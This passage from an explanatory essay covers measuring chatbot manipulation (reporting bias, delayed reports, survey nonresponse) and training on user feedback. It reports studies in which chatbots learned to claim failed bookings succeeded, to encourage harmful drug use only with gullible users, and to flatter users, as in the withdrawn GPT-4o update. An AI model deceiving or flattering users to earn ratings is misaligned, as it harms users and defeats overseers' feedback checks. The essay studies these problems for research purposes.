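If the company knew the reporting rate for each tactic, it could divide the number of crude reports by 15% and the number of skilful reports by 0.7%, which would bring the total back to 1,000. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) propose a method that accounts for such differences. They report that it can improve a classifier even when researchers don't know how the labels came about, although the method then requires other assumptions. Weighting cannot recover cases of a tactic that nobody reports.

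User reports of manipulation may not fit even a weaker assumption, that the positives most similar to negatives are the least likely to be labeled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes this pattern, which resembles the way doctors more often miss diseases with few symptoms. A detector trained on such labels still ranks cases in the right order. But manipulation that is obvious to a detector may not be obvious to a user. For example, an automated check could easily catch a false price claim that a customer has no reason to doubt. If users rarely report such claims, a detector trained on their reports will rank those claims below less certain cases that annoyed people more.

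### Reports that haven't arrived yet

Some users who haven't complained yet will do so later. Suppose all the conversations in the example took place on 1 March. Of the 50 genuine reports, 10 arrive within a week, 30 within a month and 45 within three months. On 8 March the company can't tell the 40 users who will report later from the 950 who never will. Statisticians call such data censored, because the company knows only that these users had not reported by that date.

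Censoring can make a new chatbot look better than an old one. Suppose a company releases a new version in May and, a week later, compares its reports with all those about conversations from March. Users of the new version have had at most a week to complain, while users of the old one have had about two months. The company should compare the versions over the same length of time, for example by counting only the reports that arrived within a week of each conversation.

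A delayed-feedback model lets the company use recent conversations without treating silence as a final answer. It estimates both the chance that someone will ever report and how long reports take:

P(reported within *t* days) = P(ever reported) × P(delay is at most *t* days, if reported)

Advertisers use such models because someone who clicks on an advert today may not buy until next week. In the example, past experience shows that 20% of eventual reports arrive in the first week, so the company can divide the first week's 10 reports by 20% and predict 50 in total.

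The prediction fails if the new version causes a problem that takes longer to appear. Suppose it misleads people about a free trial, and they discover the truth only when the subscription renews after a year. If one genuine report arrives in the first week, the company will predict five in total, even if 50 will eventually arrive. If the company deletes transcripts after 30 days, it also won't be able to check most of the late reports.

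Banks have long dealt with a similar delay in detecting fraud. Cardholders often have around 120 days to dispute a payment, so one that looks legitimate today may later turn out to be fraudulent. If a bank trains its fraud detector on last week's payments, some fraud will be labelled legitimate because cardholders haven't disputed it yet. Waiting until most disputes have arrived makes the labels more reliable, but the detector may then miss the latest scams.

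Chargebacks are probably better labels for card fraud than complaints are for manipulation. A stolen card leaves an unfamiliar payment on a statement, and the victim can get her money back by reporting it. Dana, who agreed to pay for the budgeting app, would recognise the payment and might never learn that the deadline was false. Some customers dispute payments they really made, so chargebacks contain errors too.

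### When a good first impression fades

Surveys have a different timing problem, because the same person may answer differently on different days. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed users for four weeks to see how their reactions changed.

The researchers altered the internal workings of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a relationship. They randomly assigned the versions to 2,028 British adults, who were asked to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. About half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the others discussed government policy.

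After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Relationship-seeking versions also left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. At the end, there was no detectable difference in emotional health, which combined measures such as depression, anxiety and general well-being (estimated effect of zero, 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). There was also no clear difference in social health, which was based on loneliness and social connection.

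Yet people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A company that relied on first-day ratings would have overestimated how much people would enjoy these versions later, and would have missed people's growing attachment.

The results do not show that the warmer versions manipulated anyone, since people enjoy many things that don't improve their mental health a month later. The study also compared versions of the AI with each other, so it can't show how using them compares with having no chatbot. Dropout is less of a worry than in most studies of this length, because about 91% of those who had at least one conversation completed the final session, and the rate did not differ between the groups.

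Measuring early can also make a conversation look worse than it will later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the control group discussed their hobbies. People who discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group straight afterwards, by 0.09 on the researchers' scale, but the difference had almost disappeared two to three weeks later.

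The advice still seems to have affected what people did. At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions about their hobbies. These figures may be too high, because participants could have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Even accurate figures would not be evidence of manipulation. Automated checks and a later review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and the researchers' filter had blocked those messages. People also do not follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants were less likely to adopt moral advice that came with bad justifications.

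The trial also shows why health outcomes would be misleading labels for conversations. In every group, including the control group, about 6–8% of participants had developed signs of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold by the follow-up. The rates were much the same whether people had discussed their problems or their hobbies. Treating each case as a sign of harmful advice would flag about one user in fifteen, even if the advice had harmed nobody. In the example with a million conversations, a 6% rate would produce 60,000 false alarms.

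### Who is left after a year?

Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a follow-up survey. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up tended to report lower well-being and less time with other people in person. The researchers did not assign anyone to use the chatbot, so this pattern may have arisen because lonely people used it more.

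Most of those who dropped out could not be reached. The researchers had recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 59.5% of the original group were no longer active there. Of the about 480 people the researchers could still have reached, more than nine in ten replied.

The 439 participants who returned for the second survey a year later differed from those who did not. They had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use, and they had completed more tasks on Prolific. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 participants in the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned in the second. Part of this drop probably comes from losing happier participants rather than from people becoming less satisfied.

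To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which has two steps. The first estimates how likely each person was to return, based on what researchers knew at the start. The second adds a term to the main analysis for how surprising it was that she did. If *z* is a person's score from the first step, that term is

λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*)

where Φ(*z*) is her estimated probability of returning and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. Someone with a 90% chance of returning gets a λ of about 0.2, and someone with a 20% chance gets about 1.4. If the second person returns anyway, something the researchers didn't measure probably encouraged her, such as a strong interest in chatbots. The correction estimates how closely such hidden influences are related to the outcome and adjusts for them.

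It relies on several assumptions:

- The model of who returns is correct.
- The hidden influences on returning and on the outcome follow a joint bell curve. Nobody can fully check this, because the outcomes of those who left are missing.
- Something in the data affects whether people return but does not otherwise affect the outcome. The correction can run without such a variable, but the results then depend heavily on the bell curve.

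In this study, that variable seems to be the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific. It strongly predicted who returned, but it may also be related to well-being. For example, people who do a lot of paid surveys may be short of money or spend more time at home. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't remove all bias from unobserved factors.

A study of manipulation would be especially vulnerable to dropout. Someone who realises that a companion app manipulated her may delete it and ignore the company's messages. If the most harmful conversations make people leave, a survey of the remaining users will make the app look safer than it is.

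### Which remedies leave which errors?

Companies can reduce these problems by choosing whom to ask instead of waiting for reports. Suppose a company invites a random 20,000 users to say whether a chatbot misled them. Of the 10,000 heavy users, 6,000 reply and 1% of those say yes. Of the 10,000 light users, only 2,000 reply and 5% of those say yes. Altogether, 160 of the 8,000 who reply, or 2%, say yes.

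The 2% is too low if light users are more likely to feel misled, because most of them didn't reply. Weighting corrects this by counting each group according to its share of the whole sample. Each group is half of the sample, so the weighted figure is the average of 1% for heavy users and 5% for light users, or 3%. This assumes that, within each group, the users who replied are like those who didn't.

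Following up with people who did not reply can test that assumption. The company picks 1,000 of the 12,000 silent users at random, offers them money and phones them. If 600 answer and 5% of those say yes, the best estimate is that 600 of all 12,000 would say yes. Adding the original 160 gives 760 of 20,000, or 3.8%. That is higher than the weighted figure, so silent users must have differed from those who replied in ways that weighting by heavy and light use did not capture. The other 400 still do not answer, and they represent 4,800 of the original sample.

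The company could instead calculate the lowest and highest figures that the missing answers allow. If all 12,000 silent users would have said no, the true figure is 0.8%, and if all would have said yes, it is 60.8%. After the follow-up, the range narrows to between 2.6% and 26.6%. The company can narrow it further by assuming, for example, that the people who still refuse are between half and three times as likely to feel misled as those who answered the phone. The range is then 3.2% to 6.2%, but it depends on that assumption being right.

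| Method | Estimate in the example | What it corrects | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random invitations | 2% | Users no longer have to seek out a complaint form | People who reply may differ from those who don't |
| Weighting | 3% | Known differences between those who reply and those who don't | Differences that the company has not measured |
| Follow-up of silent users | 3.8% | Many of the unmeasured differences | People who refuse twice may be different again |
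| Limits on the missing answers | 2.6–26.6% after the follow-up | False confidence about people who did not answer | A range that may be too wide to act on |

These methods estimate how many users would say the chatbot misled them, which may be very different from how many it manipulated. If one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, as in the first example, the sample contains only about 20 manipulated users. Even if all 20 said the chatbot misled them, they would make up less than 3% of the estimated 760 users who would say so.

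To learn how often each answer is right, the company could read the conversations of people who say yes and a random sample of those who say no. But if only 6 of the 20 manipulated users had noticed anything, the other 14 would be among more than 19,000 people who say no. Assessors would have to read nearly 1,400 of those people's conversations, on average, to find one manipulated user.

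## What happens when a system is trained on these signals?

A company can use complaints to estimate manipulation without affecting its chatbot's behaviour, even if the estimate is wrong, but training the chatbot on them can change what it does. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system tries out replies, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. If complaints lower the score, the chatbot can raise it by misleading fewer people, or by misleading them in ways they are less likely to notice. Both give the same score, so training does not favour the first. Researchers call the second feedback gaming. It requires no intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever scores well.

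### Fewer reports from a worse chatbot

Suppose version A of a chatbot manipulates 1,000 users a month, and 5% of them report it. The company trains two possible replacements and tries each on the same number of similar users.

| Version | Users it manipulates | Share of them who report it | Genuine reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| B | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| C | 900 | 5% | 45 |

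Only version C is an improvement, but version B gets the fewest reports. A company that chooses the version with the fewest reports will release B and double the number of people it manipulates. If it also assumes that the reporting rate among manipulated users is always 5%, it will estimate that B manipulates 800 people, when the actual number is 2,000.

B manipulates twice as many users as A, but each manipulated user is only 40% as likely to report it. Since 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, replacing A with B cuts reports by a fifth. The reporting rate could fall by accident, for instance because B leaves out inconvenient facts where A invented deadlines. To notice the change, the company would have to estimate the reporting rate separately for each version.

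Someone who compares two versions once may be lucky enough to avoid one like B. Training compares many replies and moves towards the higher-scoring one each time, so it is much more likely to find a version like B.

### What chatbots learned from simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. They used other language models to simulate the users, because repeatedly releasing an increasingly harmful chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

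The chatbot learned different tactics in four kinds of conversation:

- When a booking failed, users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When a user in a therapy-like conversation wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- When a user was undecided about something harmful, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
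- When a user asked about politics, the chatbot learned to agree with her views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues had designed the simulated users to reward them, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward these behaviours. The researchers concede that their set-up for undecided users was unrealistic.

Their most worrying result assumes only that a small minority of users are gullible. In the therapy-like conversations, they divided the users into a gullible minority, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and a majority who did not. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, while treating everyone else appropriately.

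A made-up example shows why training would produce this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gullible. Ordinary users give a thumbs up to 80% of responsible replies and 20% of harmful ones, and gullible users do the reverse.

| How the chatbot replies | Thumbs up from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs up from 20 gullible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibly to everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Harmfully to everyone | 196 | 16 | 212 |
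| Harmfully only to gullible users | 784 | 16 | 800 |

The third strategy scores highest. If the system gave harmful replies to the 20 gullible users, a company watching the overall approval rate would see it rise from 78.8% to 80%.

Standard tests were no better at finding the problem. After training with 2% gullible users, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy. Those tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

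The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process. This improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. They also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking at all. That is harder to catch, because people who are talked out of booking may never suspect anything, whereas a traveller with no ticket will find out at the airport.

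### Training on real users' reactions

The models in that experiment are old and small, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Later work has used reactions from real users, and its results are milder.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions and compared versions on at least a million prompts each. A version that gave this goal moderate weight received 9.7% more Love reactions than the original, and one that gave it heavy weight received 28% more. The largest increases came in role-play, companionship and relationship support. The heavily weighted version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, presumably because warm goodbyes attract Love reactions. This is far less serious than encouraging drug use, but it is also a way to raise the score without serving the user better.

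Nie, Guan and colleagues took a more cautious approach at Meta when they developed chatbots with invented personalities for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). They trained models to predict several user reactions, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators and used only two of the predicted reactions, to choose examples for training. These were whether the user would give a thumbs up and whether she would send another message within ten minutes.

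Training on the second reaction could easily reward manipulation. In the study of companion apps, many people who answered a manipulative farewell were repeating that they wanted to leave. Under Meta's definition, a reply within ten minutes would still count as continuing the conversation. Nie and colleagues consider the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

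The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings, so their contribution may have been large or small.

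Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and got good results on their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how they used the product. But if users tend to reward agreement, a model that became more agreeable by training on their ratings will also score well on a test based partly on such ratings. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company overruled them because users seemed to like the update. It later described this as "the wrong call".

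The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. User feedback therefore probably contributed both to the problem and to its discovery.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might have helped if people tire of flattery, but it would not help with users who stay happy because they never learn what the flattery did to their judgement.

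### Why flattery earns good ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much users like sycophantic answers. In one of three experiments, 800 Americans described a conflict from their own lives to a version of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

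After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people each imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read one reply. They also preferred the flattering replies.

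The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. It included no balanced chatbot, only one that took the user's side and one that criticised her. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault. The critical chatbot must have blamed some people unfairly, and they had good reason to rate it lower.

Asking users to judge a chatbot's objectivity might not help. The paper's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that participants described the two chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. The researchers suggest that people's preferences might change once they recognize the flattery, but participants gave their ratings before being told how the chatbot worked.

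Even a small preference matters in training. Suppose 84% of users approve of flattering replies and 80% approve of honest ones. That four-point gap would be a modest bias in a survey, but if training rewards only approval, a chatbot that always flatters will score higher than one that never does, so training will push the chatbot towards flattering everyone. Training Claude on thumbs-up ratings would carry the same risk.

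### Rating advice after the result

The main constructive proposal is to train on hindsight feedback, which a user gives after learning the consequences of the advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses simulated consequences, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

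They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *z* be the user's state of mind when it ends, *s* a possible state of the world, and *U*(*s*, *z*) the value to her of what she will go on to do if the world is in that state. In simplified notation,

foresight value = the sum over all *s* of *b*(*s* | *z*) × *U*(*s*, *z*)

hindsight value = the sum over all *s* of *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *z*)

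Here *b*(*s* | *z*) is how likely the user thinks each state is, and *P*(*s*) is how likely it is according to a separate model of the world. The conversation can affect what she does in both formulas, but it can affect how well she expects things to turn out only in the first.

For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. Buying one with 8K would be worth 1 to her, buying one without it −1, and leaving empty-handed 0. A dishonest chatbot tells her that one of them has 8K, and she buys it, 95% sure of the claim. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, and the hindsight value is −1. An honest chatbot tells her that none has 8K, and she leaves, which is worth 0 by either measure. The lie would score higher than the truth on feedback given straight away, but lower on hindsight feedback.

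In the experiments, training worked as follows:

1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see their details, but she can't.
2. She chooses a product or leaves without one.
3. A language model serving as the world model works out the result, such as whether the television has 8K. Keeping the conversation out of its input stops the chatbot's claims from influencing it.
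4. An evaluator, also a language model, compares two conversations together with their results and picks the better service.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that the evaluator preferred.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots the same way, but without the third step. They measured how well each chatbot served its customers. Leaving without a product scored 0, and buying one that did not meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $2,000 when a $1,000 television would have met the requirement scored 0.5.

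In one set of simulations, training a chatbot on immediate feedback raised its average satisfaction rating to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average score for how well customers fared fell to −0.71. Training on feedback given with hindsight led to a lower rating, 0.41, but a much better customer score, 0.18.

The researchers then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Participants received a requirement, asked about invented products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

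| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second satisfaction rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that asked for feedback only at the end of the conversation could not have told which chatbot was misleading people. The second ratings differed clearly. Real people gave these ratings to a chatbot trained entirely on simulated reactions, which is some evidence that the simulation was good enough for this task.

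The task was easy, however. It used only ten shopping scenarios, participants chose their questions from a short menu, and each purchase either met its one requirement or did not.

### What hindsight can still miss

Simulated results may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to exploit such errors by distorting what it says, since the world model never sees the conversation. When they replaced the large world model with the small model they were training, customers' average score in the same simulations fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71.

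But the chatbot influences what people choose, and the errors may be larger for some choices than for others. Suppose the world model assumes that a fund loses money in one year out of ten, when it actually loses money in three. Training will then reward a chatbot for steering people into the fund. Checking whether a television has 8K is also much easier than predicting whether someone will be glad in five years that she left her husband.

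The simulation also has to stop at some point. Liang and colleagues show that the evaluator's choices come closer to the ideal as she sees further ahead, because each later period counts for less. If the benefits are steady and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the share of the total value beyond the first *n* periods is γ<sup>*n*</sup>. If γ is 0.95 a month, 54% of the value lies beyond the first year. A simulation that stopped after a few weeks would miss most of what a companion app might do to someone like Omar. The method also assumes a person's preferences stay the same, so it doesn't avoid the circularity of asking someone to judge an app that has changed what they want.

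A more basic problem is that some people never learn what went wrong. In the human experiment, those who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot had falsely told a customer that no television had 8K, she would have left with no reason to lower her rating. The researchers' own score would have been 0 when she could have had up to 1, but she would not have known about the loss. Hindsight feedback would also miss the harm done by the booking chatbot that talked people out of their trips. Even a buyer who learned that her television had 8K, but nothing else, would not discover that a suitable one cost half as much.

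Developers can give simulated users more complete information than real users ever get. For example, the evaluator can learn about the television that the customer never saw. Liang and colleagues tried this, and it also kept customers' ratings in line with how well the chatbot had served them. Repeating the simulation also averages out the good and bad luck that distorts regret over real purchases.

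Even an evaluator who knew exactly how a user's decision turned out could reward manipulation. If the chatbot uses a false deadline to get Dana to subscribe and the plan saves her money, an evaluator who sees only the savings will reward the conversation. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to learn that the deadline was false and penalise the lie itself, so the label would depend partly on how the chatbot persuaded her.

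### Keeping some signals out of training

Another precaution is to train on some signals and keep others only for checking the result. A company might train on annotators' comparisons and never on complaints or follow-up surveys. If the training signal then improves while surveyed regret rises, the company gets a warning it would have lost by training on both. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the GPT-4o update and to judge it, so those ratings were not an independent check.

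Separate signals can share a weakness. Nie and colleagues trained their chatbots against one preference model and also evaluated them with a second, to reduce the risk of gaming. Both models had learned from annotators' preferences, so if the annotators liked flattery, both would tend to reward it. For the same reason, a company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and checks the result with a satisfaction survey may see both scores improve as users become less likely to notice manipulation.

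Choosing which version to release by comparing complaints is also a form of optimisation, even if no complaint enters the training data. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of misleading people so smoothly that it draws fewer complaints than any honest candidate. If a company trains twenty and releases the one with the fewest complaints, the chance that it releases a misleading one rises to 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The company could reserve another signal for a final check, but once it rejects a candidate on that check and tries again, it begins to optimise that signal too.

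Leaving user feedback out of training also discards useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two language models revise answers that real users had complained about. The stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's comment and 70% without it. The weaker model fixed it in 53% of cases with the comment and 26% without it. Another model judged whether the problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with people on these real conversations. When only the revision based on the comment had fixed the problem, a judge model often failed to prefer that revision.

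Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only negative comments that would apply to anyone asking the same question, such as corrections of factual errors. A developer could perhaps train on these comments and leave out general approval. Someone can check whether a correction is right, but a thumbs up doesn't show what the user liked.

Replacing users with AI judges would not remove the problem either, even though the judges aren't the ones being flattered. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that training on automated scores can make a model more sycophantic if the scoring instructions count validation or avoiding conflict as signs of support.

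Finally, even if a signal is kept out of training, a company that looks only at the average can miss harm to a small group. If a chatbot manipulates the most gullible 2% of its users and half of them come to regret it, the overall regret rate rises by one percentage point, which the company could easily mistake for chance or a change in the mix of conversations. Separate figures for vulnerable users would show the problem more clearly, but the company would have to identify those users and keep that information from the chatbot, which could otherwise learn to use it, as the chatbot in the experiment did.
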